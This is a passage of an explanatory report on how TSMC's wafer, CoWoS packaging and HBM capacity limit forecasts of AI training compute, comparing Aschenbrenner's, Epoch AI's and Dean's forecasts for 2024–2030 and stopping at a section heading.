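# TSMC's chip production capacity as a limit in forecasts of AI computing power

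## How factory output becomes a limit on AI training

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the world's advanced AI chips, the processors that developers use to train and run AI models. AI forecasters use its production capacity to estimate how much computing power the industry could have in a given year and how large a single training run could get.

A training run is the computation that produces a model, and it can occupy thousands of chips for months. Forecasters measure its size by its training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations, or floating-point operations (FLOP), that the chips perform. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 2e25 FLOP (2 followed by 25 zeros).

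In a 2024 study of how far the growth in training compute could continue, the research institute Epoch AI put that growth at about 4x a year and credited it with a significant part of the improvement in AI models. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown somewhat more slowly, by about 3.3x a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Six more years at 4x would multiply the largest training run by about 4,000, but the trend doesn't show whether anyone could build that much hardware. Forecasters therefore pick an input that a training run needs, estimate how much of it will exist, and calculate the largest run it would support. The result is an upper bound, and a developer may stop well short of it for lack of money.

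Like electricity and training data, chips are an input that can limit AI training. They are attractive to forecasters because their supply depends on so few companies. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD each design their own AI chips, and all rely on TSMC to make them. The main exception is Huawei, which accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. US export controls restricted it from using TSMC.

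On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said that a new factory, or fab, takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. A fab that TSMC approves today therefore adds little to supply in the next few years, and forecasters can roughly estimate near-term capacity from the fabs that already exist or are under construction. The estimate is rough because TSMC can also raise output without a new building. Wei mentioned converting machines from older to newer generations of technology and getting more wafers out of existing lines.

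### How an AI chip is made

Manufacturing starts with a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across on which TSMC prints many copies of a processor, called dies. TSMC's generations of manufacturing technology are called process nodes (N5, N3 and N2, from older to newer), and the newest nodes make up its leading-edge capacity. Nvidia's H100, the standard unit in this field, is made on a process called 4N. TSMC's revenue reports include 4N under 5-nanometre technology, so a forecaster who counts N5 wafers is also counting the wafers used for the H100.

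The processor needs data very quickly, so AI chips include high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies right beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM and ship it to TSMC.

TSMC then joins the processor and the memory using a form of advanced packaging called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). It places them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring with short, dense connections. Conventional packaging cannot achieve that density, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), so a shortage of CoWoS can delay chips whose silicon is ready. In an H100, according to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, the processor die measures 814 square millimetres and has six memory positions around it. Five hold working 16 GB stacks, and the sixth holds a dummy.

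These steps happen weeks apart. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 assume that the processor silicon is fabricated about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that CoWoS packaging takes place about 8 weeks before. A more detailed Epoch AI dataset uses 10 weeks for the silicon because it counts from the completion of the wafer. The designer has to obtain the HBM before packaging begins. After the chips ship, the buyer has to install them in a data centre, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) considers delays of one or two quarters for this step. With a one-quarter delay, silicon from early September might ship in finished chips at the end of December and be in use around the end of March. A forecast of the computing power available in one year therefore depends partly on wafer production in the previous year.

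### Counting the chips

A finished chip needs all three inputs, so the number of chips that the industry can produce is the smallest of three numbers:

**chips produced = the smallest of (chips the wafers allow, chips the packaging allows, chips the HBM allows)**

The input that sets this minimum is the binding constraint. While it binds, a larger supply of the other two adds nothing to output.

To estimate the number of working dies, a forecaster multiplies the number of wafers by the number of dies that fit on each one and by the yield, the fraction of dies that work. A 300 mm wafer has the area of about 86 H100 dies, but fewer fit because the dies are rectangular and the wafer is round, and defects ruin some of those. Epoch AI gives typical yields of 50% to 85% at advanced nodes, with lower yields for large dies than for small ones. Epoch AI assumed 28 usable H100 dies per wafer in its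 2024 study, while Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used 35 in a forecast of the same year.

Packaging output is calculated the same way, by multiplying the number of CoWoS wafers by the number of packages per wafer and the fraction of packages that survive. That fraction is 95% to 99% for the mature version of the process. A failed package also destroys the processor and memory inside it, which are the other two inputs.

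For HBM, the forecaster divides the total supply by the amount in each chip, so the result depends heavily on the chip's design. An H100 has 80 GB and Nvidia's later B300 has 288 GB, so the memory for 3.6 million H100s is enough for only 1 million B300s.

Forecasters have to infer most of these supplies. Epoch AI estimates wafer production by dividing TSMC's revenue from each node by an estimated price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, $8.01 billion of N3 revenue at about $20,000 a wafer comes to about 400,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000 for the same quarter, and the two sets of estimates differed by 4% to 13% over the year. Packaging and memory supplies are harder to estimate. TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so the figures come from industry analysts, and memory makers do not consistently report HBM revenue separately.

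Phones and PCs also use leading-edge silicon, whereas CoWoS and HBM go almost entirely into AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers it tracked took over 90% of the world's CoWoS and HBM in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced processor silicon. The wafer number in the formula therefore depends both on how many wafers TSMC makes and on how many AI companies can win from other customers. Epoch AI calls wafers a "softer constraint" in 2024 and 2025 because a chip designer could outbid a phone maker without waiting for a new fab. But the supply available from other customers is limited, and by March 2026 *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) ranked N3 wafers among the biggest constraints on AI computing.

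Some chips are much faster than others, so forecasters convert the total into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same combined FLOP/s (operations per second). Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 amount to roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of these would have been running by then if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two.

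### From chips to a training run

The second step turns chips into training compute:

**training compute = chips × share given to one run × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds of training**

The chips in this formula are the accumulated stock, so forecasters add up several years of factory output. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading AI chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A run in 2030 could therefore use chips from several earlier years, although older chips count for less in H100-equivalents.

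An H100 performs about 1e15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about 2e15 with less precise 8-bit numbers, so this choice alone can make two forecasts differ by a factor of two. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, so a training run achieves only a fraction of this peak speed, called utilisation. Epoch AI used 40% in its 2024 calculations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15% to 35% for the main phase of training on the H800, a variant of the H100 with slower connections, and less for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI allowed two to nine months for a run. Developers have a reason not to train for much longer, because better chips and training methods keep arriving during a run.

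The formula can be checked against Llama 3.1 405B, whose training details are public. Meta trained the model on 16,000 H100s for 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds. At 1e15 FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation, that comes to 4e25 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure.

The last term, a single developer's share of the world's chips, is probably the hardest to estimate. Several companies compete for these chips, and Epoch AI assumed in 2024 that one developer would hold between 10% and 40% of them. More recent estimates are near the bottom of that range. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI puts at 10% to 15% of the world's operating supply. Google owned around a quarter of all AI computing power, but its AI lab, Google DeepMind, probably had access to less than half of Google's total.

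A developer also needs its chips for other work. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 roughly evenly between research and development, which includes training, and serving its products to users. The final runs that produce released models account for a minority of research and development spending. Denain and Wu estimate their share at about 10% at OpenAI in 2024, and 12% and 23% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Much of the rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These percentages can't be used directly as the share in the formula, because they cover spending over a year or so, and a developer could still use most of its machines for one run for a few months. But they suggest that a run using a quarter of the world's chips would be a far bigger commitment than any developer has been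 making.

### An illustrative example

These round numbers are illustrative and describe no particular year. Suppose 100,000 wafers go to AI chips, each wafer yields 35 H100s, and there is just enough packaging and HBM for all 3.5 million chips. One developer gets a quarter of them, or 875,000, and trains a model for 1e7 seconds, a little under four months. At 1e15 FLOP/s and 40% utilisation, each chip contributes 4e21 FLOP, so the whole run uses 3.5e27 FLOP, about 90 times as much as the Llama run. If each wafer yielded 28 chips instead of 35, the total would be 2.8e27 FLOP.

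The developer also has to power the chips. An H100 draws 700 watts at full load. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.96 for servers and networking and by 1.2 for cooling and other building overheads, which gives about 1,700 watts per chip. The 875,000 chips therefore need about 1.5 gigawatts. For comparison, the data centres that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 had a total capacity of 1.9 gigawatts.

Whether chips or power limits the size of a training run depends on how much electricity the developer can get. With 3 gigawatts, the developer can run every chip it has on half the electricity, so chips are the limit and a new power station would not make the run larger. If it can get only 1 gigawatt, it can run about 588,000 chips and the other 287,000 sit idle. More wafers would not help in that case because power is the limit. The table adds two cases in which TSMC has half as much packaging capacity.

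| Packaging | Power available | Chips in the run | Training compute | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for 3.5 million chips | 3 GW | 875,000 | 3.5e27 FLOP | Chips |
| Enough for 3.5 million chips | 1 GW | 588,000 | 2.4e27 FLOP | Power |
| Enough for 1.75 million chips | 3 GW | 437,500 | 1.75e27 FLOP | Chips (packaging) |
| Enough for 1.75 million chips | 1 GW | 437,500 | 1.75e27 FLOP | Chips (packaging) |

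If power is plentiful, halving packaging capacity halves the size of the training run. With 1 gigawatt of power, the run shrinks by only about a quarter, because some of the lost chips would have sat idle for lack of power anyway. Packaging then replaces power as the limit, since the remaining 437,500 chips need only about 0.74 gigawatts. In both packaging-limited cases, TSMC still has the silicon for 3.5 million chips but can package only half of it.

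## The forecasts of 2024: power first, chips second

In the summer of 2024, Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI each extended this kind of calculation to 2030. Both expected developers to run short of electricity before chips. They used different methods, and both showed enough of their working for a reader to check it.

### Aschenbrenner's estimate

Aschenbrenner published his forecast in June 2024 in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He began with training clusters, the groups of chips that train a single model. The compute used for the largest runs had been growing by about half an order of magnitude (roughly 3x) a year. He estimated that GPT-4's 2022 cluster had about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so the trend implied 1 million in 2026 and 100 million in 2030. At about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the 2030 cluster would draw 100 gigawatts,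 more than 20% of US electricity production.

Other clusters, and the chips that serve products to users, come on top of that. Aschenbrenner guessed that total AI investment would double every year, and he compared the resulting demand with TSMC's current leading-edge output and with US electricity production. (He didn't expect all the data centres to be in the US. It is just a yardstick.)

| Year | AI chips shipped, in H100-equivalents | Share of TSMC's 2024 leading-edge capacity | Share of US electricity production |
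|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5–10 million | 5–10% | 1–2% |
| 2026 | tens of millions | about 25% | 5% |
| 2028 | about 100 million | about 100% | 20% |
| 2030 | many hundreds of millions | 4 times capacity | 100% |

A footnote explains the chip column. TSMC had capacity for over 150,000 wafers a month at 5 nm, was ramping up to 100,000 at 3 nm and probably had another 150,000 or so at 7 nm. Aschenbrenner rounded the total to 400,000 a month, or 4.8 million a year. At 35 H100s per wafer, 5–10 million H100-equivalents need about 143,000 to 286,000 wafers. That is 3–6% of the annual total, or 5–10% without the 7 nm capacity, which gives his overall range of 3–10%.

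The rest of the table seems to leave out 7 nm. The 100 million H100-equivalents for 2028 would take about 2.9 million wafers, which is close to 100% of the 5 nm and 3 nm capacity but only 60% of the total when 7 nm is included. The table also appears to hold output at 35 H100-equivalents per wafer through 2028. Later chips might get more computing power from the same silicon, but it is hard to say how much more. Nvidia's next chip, the B100, was effectively two H100s "stapled together", as Aschenbrenner put it, and much of its extra speed therefore came from extra silicon.

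### Idle phones and busy data centres

In every row of that table, AI needs a larger share of TSMC's capacity than of US electricity, so it isn't obvious why power should run out first.

Part of the answer is that AI companies could take wafers from other customers. Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had made this point in June 2023 on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. Nvidia accounted for less than 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2021, and most of that was not for AI chips. Shulman concluded that existing fabs could increase their output of AI chips more than tenfold. He thought this would be enough for a $100 billion training run, but that a $1 trillion run would need new fabs. He expected very high AI revenue to lead buyers to pay far more for faster construction.

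The other part of the answer, which Aschenbrenner also credits to Shulman, is that when TSMC moves a wafer from phones to AI, electricity demand rises steeply while demand for wafers stays the same. Smartphones accounted for close to half of leading-edge demand. A phone's processor is designed to save battery and sits idle most of the time, while an AI chip runs near full power day and night.

A wafer yields roughly 35 H100s, which at 1 kilowatt each draw 35 kilowatts. If, for illustration, the same wafer had instead yielded 500 phone processors averaging 0.2 watts each, they would draw 100 watts in total. If TSMC built no new fabs but devoted a full year of its 5 nm and 3 nm capacity, about 3 million wafers, to H100s, the chips would need about 105 gigawatts. That is about a fifth of US electricity production, which had grown barely 5% in a decade.

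Once AI chips have taken over the phone makers' wafers, though, any further growth needs new fabs. Aschenbrenner's table reaches that point around 2028.

Packaging and memory had no such reserve, so Aschenbrenner named them as the main near-term limit on GPU production. He thought they were comparatively easy to expand, and pointed to the packaging plants TSMC was building that year.

### The fabs that 2030 would need

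Aschenbrenner wrote that TSMC would need dozens of new "Gigafabs" by the end of the decade. Each Gigafab costs around $20 billion and can start 100,000 wafers a month. He wrote that the total cost, including memory, packaging and networking, could exceed $1 trillion.

His table implies fewer fabs than that. Four times the existing 400,000 wafers a month is 1.6 million, or 16 Gigafabs. If AI took over all of the existing capacity, only 12 new ones would be needed. Leaving out 7 nm lowers the range from 12–16 to 7–10. Even 16 fabs would cost only $320 billion, so about two-thirds of the trillion would have to be spent on everything else, or on a bigger expansion than the table implies.

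Expanding capacity fast enough looks harder than paying for it. Aschenbrenner noted that TSMC had roughly doubled in five years and would need to grow at least twice as fast, but he measured this by revenue, which also rises when TSMC raises its prices. Epoch AI counted wafers instead and found that TSMC's total capacity grew by 8% a year from 2014 to 2023, while its capital expenditure (capex), the money it spends on factories and machines, grew by 15% a year. At 8% a year, capacity in 2030 would be about 1.6 times the 2024 level. Quadrupling it by then would require growth of 26% a year.

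Epoch AI also estimated that capex growth of 50% a year would expand TSMC's capacity by about 27% a year, if capacity kept growing at about half the rate of capex, as it had in the past. Six years of this would produce Aschenbrenner's fourfold increase, but TSMC's annual capex would be eleven times its starting level. The 8% figure covers all of TSMC's nodes, and leading-edge capacity can grow faster than the total when TSMC converts older lines. Even so, Epoch AI expected leading-edge output to grow by only 5–20% a year, reaching 1.3 to 3 times its 2024 level by 2030.

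Aschenbrenner doubted that TSMC would want to expand that quickly, and thought the biggest obstacle might be the company "not even trying". TSMC was forecasting that AI demand would grow by 50% a year, which he called "glacial". If shipments grew at that rate from 7.5 million H100-equivalents in 2024, they would reach about 85 million in 2030. Four times the 5 nm and 3 nm capacity in his table is about 420 million.

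### Epoch AI's chip model

Epoch AI's study followed in August 2024. If the 4x trend held, the largest run in 2030 would use about 2e29 FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow: power, chips, training data, and latency (the unavoidable delays as a computation passes through a model's layers and between chips). Most of the inputs were ranges, and the ranges in the results are 80% confidence intervals.

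The chip model starts with GPU production and assumes it will grow by 30–100% a year, in line with packaging and memory. TSMC was raising its CoWoS capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to a projected 33,000–35,000 by the end of 2024, and planned to increase it by 60% a year through 2026. SK Hynix expected HBM demand to grow by 60% a year. TSMC's own forecast for AI servers, which Aschenbrenner considered very slow, was 50% a year. Epoch AI converted this to about 35% a year in chip volume after allowing for price rises, which puts it near the bottom of the model's range. Over six years, growth of 30–100% a year would result in 5 to 64 times as many GPUs.

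Wafer supply then limits this growth. Epoch AI assumed that TSMC was making 100,000 to 330,000 leading-edge wafers (nodes below 7 nm) a month. With growth of 5–20% a year, the total by 2030 is 10 million to 37 million wafers, of which about 20% go to data-centre GPUs. Each year's new chips perform 44% more FLOP/s than the previous year's.

The model assigns about 26% of the accumulated stock to the largest training run. Google probably held the largest stock of any company in early 2024, around a third of the world total, and Epoch AI assumed that a developer would use 80% of its chips for training. It reasoned that a developer uses about as much compute to serve a generation of models as it used to train them. If training compute grows 4x a year, serving last year's models takes only a quarter as much compute as training this year's.

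The median result is 100 million H100-equivalents and 9e29 FLOP. The range is 20 million to 400 million chips, or 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP. The formula from the previous section reproduces the median if 100 million chips run at the H100's 8-bit speed and 40% utilisation for a little over four months.

The 26% share now looks high compared with OpenAI's share in 2025. But a training run using 10% of the stock would still reach about 3.5e29 FLOP, so a smaller share alone wouldn't have stopped the trend from continuing.

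### Why the wafer ceiling barely mattered

Epoch AI reported that the limit on wafer production did not significantly affect its results by 2030, and a rough calculation shows why. The 2 million H100s it expected Nvidia to ship in 2024 needed about 71,000 wafers, or 3% of the 2.2 million TSMC was making each year at 5 nm and 3 nm. If GPU production grows by 60% a year and wafer production by 12%, GPUs would need about 28% of the wafers in 2030. They would need more wafers than TSMC makes only near the top of the range, where GPU production doubles every year.

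But this result depends heavily on the starting point. Those 2 million chips are only H100s, whereas Aschenbrenner estimated that all AI chips, including Google's and Amazon's, required 143,000 to 286,000 wafers in the same year. If that number grew 60% a year, AI chips would take between 55% and 110% of leading-edge wafers in 2030. The limit was therefore closer than it seemed, and the shortage of N3 wafers in 2026 came well before either forecast had expected one.

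Epoch AI also calculated an upper bound, which assumes that TSMC devotes all its capacity at 5 nm and below to GPUs from 2024 to 2030, with no constraints from packaging or memory. The largest training run would then reach 1e30 to 2e31 FLOP, at least five times the 2e29 FLOP that the trend required. The scenario had a partial precedent, since Apple took around 90% of TSMC's 3 nm production in 2023. Epoch AI thought it plausible that Nvidia could outbid Apple, but left that possibility out of its main forecast.

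### Why power came first

The power estimate starts from about 40 gigawatts of US data-centre capacity in 2024, which grows 15% a year to reach 90 gigawatts by 2030. Epoch AI expected uses other than AI to take 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. The largest training run would get 26% of that, or about 8 gigawatts. The full range is 2 to 45 gigawatts, with the power drawn from many sites.

| Limit | Largest training run in 2030 |
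|---|---|
| Power | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP |
| Chips | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP |
| Chips, with all TSMC output at 5 nm and below going to GPUs | 1e30 to 2e31 FLOP |
| All four constraints together | about 2e29 FLOP |

Epoch AI expected chips to become about four times as energy-efficient by 2030, so an H100-equivalent would need roughly 425 watts instead of 1,700. The median supply of 100 million H100-equivalents would then need about 43 gigawatts, almost the top of the power range. The central power estimate of 8 gigawatts would run only 19 million of them, about a fifth, which would be enough to complete a 2e29 run in about five months.

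The ranges for power and chips overlap a lot, so this ordering is a best guess. It also partly reflects how Epoch AI treated the two inputs. Epoch AI assumed that chip production could grow at boom rates, but limited power to what utilities and independent analysts were forecasting, because it couldn't tell how much an all-out effort would increase the power supply. A forecaster who allowed for a similar boom in power might well have reversed the order.

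Epoch AI called power "more malleable" than chip production. Many companies build power plants, and the US added a net 250 gigawatts of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010. Epoch AI thought suppliers could add another 100 gigawatts if they planned three to five years ahead, although new transmission lines typically take about ten years and could cause delays. It estimated that powering the GPUs in 2030 would cost about 40% as much as the GPUs themselves, which a developer able to buy the chips could probably afford. Fewer companies make chips, and new fabs need a lot of capital and highly specialised workers.

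Aschenbrenner was even more confident. He calculated that 1,200 new gas wells and about $100 billion of gas power plants could supply a 100-gigawatt cluster, and he blamed permitting rules and climate commitments for obstructing this.

### Risks outside both forecasts

Neither forecast models an interruption of supply from Taiwan. Aschenbrenner mentions this risk only in passing, as a reason for the US to subsidise domestic chipmaking, and he cared more about locating data centres in the US than about locating fabs there. This is a serious gap in a forecast for 2030, because if production grows by 60% a year, over 60% of all the chips made from 2024 to 2030 are made in the last two years. If each year's chips are also 44% faster than the previous year's, those two years account for about 80% of the computing power. A blockade at the end of 2028 would therefore cut off most of the chips that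 the 2030 training run relies on.

Both also assume that TSMC's growth depends on money and willingness to expand, and leave out the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns on wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. By March 2026, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis had said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that ASML would be the top constraint in 2030.

### Where the two forecasts agree and differ

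The two forecasts agree closely on the size of the largest training run. Aschenbrenner gave no FLOP figure for 2030, but his forecast of a cluster 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's implies about 2e29 FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's. His 100 million H100-equivalents also match Epoch AI's median for the chips available to one run. Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI both expected packaging and memory to limit GPU production in the near term, and both thought a determined effort could overcome the shortage of power.

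Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI differ most on how much power that run would take. Aschenbrenner's cluster would draw 100 gigawatts, while Epoch AI estimated about 6 gigawatts for the same 2e29 FLOP. Most of the gap comes from the number of chips. Aschenbrenner scaled up GPT-4's cluster and in effect kept its training time and efficiency, whereas Epoch AI assumed 8-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation and a six-month run, which would require only about 16 million H100-equivalents. The rest comes from the energy efficiency of future chips, since Aschenbrenner allowed 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent and Epoch AI's figures imply less than half that.

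The forecasts also relied on TSMC to different degrees. Epoch AI could reach 2e29 FLOP with modest growth in wafer production, because it expected GPUs to take only about a fifth of the wafers. Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2030, with several giant clusters and far more chips serving users, required TSMC to quadruple its leading-edge capacity. In his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he said that AI would "pretty soon" involve building giant new fabs.

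Later readers disagreed about the forecasts' shared view that power would become a limit before chips did. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, counted it among the predictions that had come true, while Patel argued that scaling power in the US would not be a problem.

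## 2025: packaging and memory run short while TSMC expands cautiously

The next detailed forecast of chip supply was Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), which accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over much of AI research during 2027. *Compute Forecast* estimated that the world had 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 and would have 100 million by the end of 2027, growth of about 2.25x a year. Sales estimates now exist for the first year of the forecast.

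### More silicon and better chips

Dean gets this figure by multiplying two growth rates. Each year, chips deliver 1.35x as much computing power from the same area of silicon, and chipmakers produce 1.65x as much AI silicon. New GPUs are often faster partly because they are bigger, so he measures chips by area. For example, he expected Nvidia's Rubin GPU to be six times as fast as the H100 but to use about 2.4 times as much silicon. That is a 2.5x improvement for the same area over three years, or about 1.35x a year, which matches Epoch AI's historical trend.

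The 1.65x depends on packaging and HBM. Dean cites the same company projections as Epoch AI's 2024 study, in which each grows about 1.6x a year. Both kinds of capacity had reportedly grown 2.5x in 2024, so he assumed that the companies would beat their plans and double output every year. He then divided by 1.2 because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make, which gave a rate close to the companies' own projections. The 1.2 is a judgement call, and without it the world's stock would grow by 2.7x a year.

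Wafer supply doesn't limit AI chip production in Dean's forecast before 2028. He estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's N5 and N3 output in 2023, and that even if their production doubled every year, they would need no more than about 40% of existing capacity by 2027. After that, he expected wafer supply to slow the growth in chip production from 1.65x a year to around 1.25x. In Aschenbrenner's table, AI chip production reaches the limit of existing fabs at about the same time.

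| Year | New chips, in H100-equivalents | Stock at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 million | 8.5 million |
| 2025 | 11 million | 18 million |
| 2026 | 25 million | 40 million |
| 2027 | 60 million | 100 million |

Dean's figure of 18 million for the end of 2025 is close to Epoch AI's later estimate that chip companies had sold about 20 million, but partly by luck. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so it must have started the year at around 7 million. Dean started from 8.5 million and expected the stock to roughly double, so his high starting point largely offset his low growth estimate. His figure also looks too high if it means chips in use, since only 12 to 16 million were running by then.

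Dean's growth rate has held up fairly well. In his table, new production grows 2.2x to 2.4x a year. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of newly sold chips had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024.

Epoch AI published its own update, *AI in 2030*, in September 2025, commissioned by Google DeepMind. It extends existing trends and contains no new wafer count. On those trends, the installed stock grows 2.3x a year and the largest training run reaches 1e29 FLOP by 2030, half the figure in the 2024 study. The report still lists chip production among possible bottlenecks, but Epoch AI concluded that none of them was clearly an obstacle.

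That conclusion depends on one developer using a much larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs used about 2.5% of installed capacity while they were running, and expected training compute to grow 1,000-fold by 2030. Five years of growth at 2.3x a year would multiply installed capacity by only 64. Unless training runs get longer or more efficient, the largest one would need about 39% of the world's capacity, compared with 26% in the 2024 model.

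### What AI chips used in 2025

Dean had assumed that packaging and memory would run short before wafers. Epoch AI checked this for 2025 by estimating the supply of each input and how much of it Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used.

Epoch AI estimated wafer supply by scaling up its revenue-based count of TSMC's output, because TSMC has only about 90% of the world's advanced capacity. It estimated packaging capacity by interpolating linearly between analysts' year-end figures. It measured HBM in dollars, starting from the memory maker Micron's estimates that the market was worth $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. It also shifted each supply window back to allow for manufacturing time.

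To estimate demand, Epoch AI started with estimated chip sales and added chips that Nvidia and AMD had started or finished but not yet sold. It then used each chip model's die size, memory and yields to calculate what that model had consumed. Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gave each one a range and ran a simulation that repeatedly picked values from them. The published shares are the medians of the results. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for a later, quarterly version of the dataset gives slightly lower shares.

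| Input | Supply for chips shipped in 2025 | Four designers' share, first estimate | Later estimate for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 nm wafers | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | about 12% | about 10% |
| CoWoS packaging | 580,000–625,000 wafers | over 90% | about 87% |
| HBM | about $31.6 billion | over 90% | about 90% |

Wei repeatedly described CoWoS as sold out through 2025 and into 2026, and SK Hynix and Micron had sold all their HBM for the year. This is better evidence of a shortage than AI companies' high share of CoWoS. Hardly anyone else uses CoWoS, so that share would be high even if some packaging lines stood idle.

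The quarterly figures suggest that the tightest input shifted from packaging to memory during 2025. The four designers used 98–99% of CoWoS capacity around the start of the year, but only 83–86% from the second quarter on, as TSMC expanded. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia's new chips needed far more memory, and its HBM consumption rose by about $16 billion in a year when the whole market grew by $17 billion. But part of the increase in the four designers' share came from US export controls, which cut off much of China's supply at the end of 2024.

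The figures of 99% for packaging and 97% for memory are among the least reliable. In the first quarter of 2025, estimated packaging demand was so close to supply that it exceeded supply in many simulations. The memory figure for the last quarter depends heavily on what Nvidia's unsold inventory contained, which the company doesn't disclose. Epoch AI has more confidence in its annual totals, which agree with several outside estimates.

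Those totals are also uncertain because Epoch AI infers the number of chips from revenue, so a wrong guess about prices or the mix of models affects all three shares. It probably undercounts Google and Amazon, whose manufacturing partners hold their unfinished chips, and it leaves out smaller designers such as Microsoft and Meta. The simulation also picks each value independently, so if several guesses are wrong in the same direction, the true uncertainty is larger than the published ranges. Still, only a very large error would close the gap between 10% of wafers and around 90% of packaging and memory.

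### Packaging grew faster than planned

AnandTech reported that TSMC's plan, announced in May 2024, to expand CoWoS capacity by 60% a year would more than quadruple the 2023 level by the end of 2026. Readers can check the first two years against the analysts' figures in Epoch AI's study.

| End of year | Estimated CoWoS wafers a month | Growth between midpoints | Path at 60% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
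| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – | 14,500 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6x | 23,200 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9x | 37,100 |

The smallest increase these ranges allow, from 16,000 to 65,000, is still fourfold in two years. TSMC therefore reached roughly the level it had planned for the end of 2026 about a year early, mostly because of growth in 2024. Growth in 2025 was close to the doubling Dean had assumed, but it could have been as low as 63% if capacity went from the top of one range to the bottom of the next. In May 2026, TSMC projected growth of more than 80% a year through 2027 for CoWoS and SoIC, another advanced packaging process, according to Focus Taiwan.

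Packaging plants are quicker to build than fabs. TSMC's Jun He said in September 2024 that the company could build one in under two years, down from three to five, according to the market research firm TrendForce. A packaging shortage that TSMC noticed in 2023 could therefore be mostly over by 2025, when a fab approved in 2023 might only just be starting production.

### Why spare wafers were not a lasting reserve

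AI chips used only about a tenth of advanced wafers in 2025, and other chips used the rest. Apple alone probably took more N3 wafers than all four AI chip designers combined.

AI chips were also moving from N5 to N3, which made up only 37% of TSMC's combined output on the two nodes in 2025. Dean added the two nodes together, which made the reserve look larger than it was for the newest chips. Dean's forecast for 2027 requires as much silicon as 25 million H100s, or 0.7 to 0.9 million wafers at 28 to 35 chips per wafer. That is 21–26% of TSMC's combined N5 and N3 output in 2025. If all of it were made at N3, it would take 56–70% of that year's N3 output.

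Beyond that reserve, growth depends on new capacity. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025) argued that each further expansion would take longer than the last because it depends on inputs that take longer to build. Investors also expand in steps, checking the returns on each before paying for the next, because they don't know what a much larger supply of computing power will earn.

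| Main constraint | One lab's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A fab upgrade takes about two years because the machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and TSMC then has to install them and raise yields. Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. On the existing trend, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing hardware around 2030, but longer lead times would push that back to about 2035.

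The weak point is the assumption that investors wait for one step to pay off before starting the next. Epoch AI acknowledged that investors could commit earlier if they had better ways of predicting AI's economic value, and that determined builders can move much faster than usual. xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while projects of that size typically take one to two years. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since the essay mentions both eight months and a year per tenfold increase.

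So far the slowdown is hard to see. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025. Growth across the industry may have slowed in Epoch AI's sales data through 2026, but the change isn't statistically significant. The argument applies to a lab's total computing power, so for another year or two a lab could keep increasing the size of its training runs at the old rate by giving them a larger share of its chips.

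### Who pays for an empty fab

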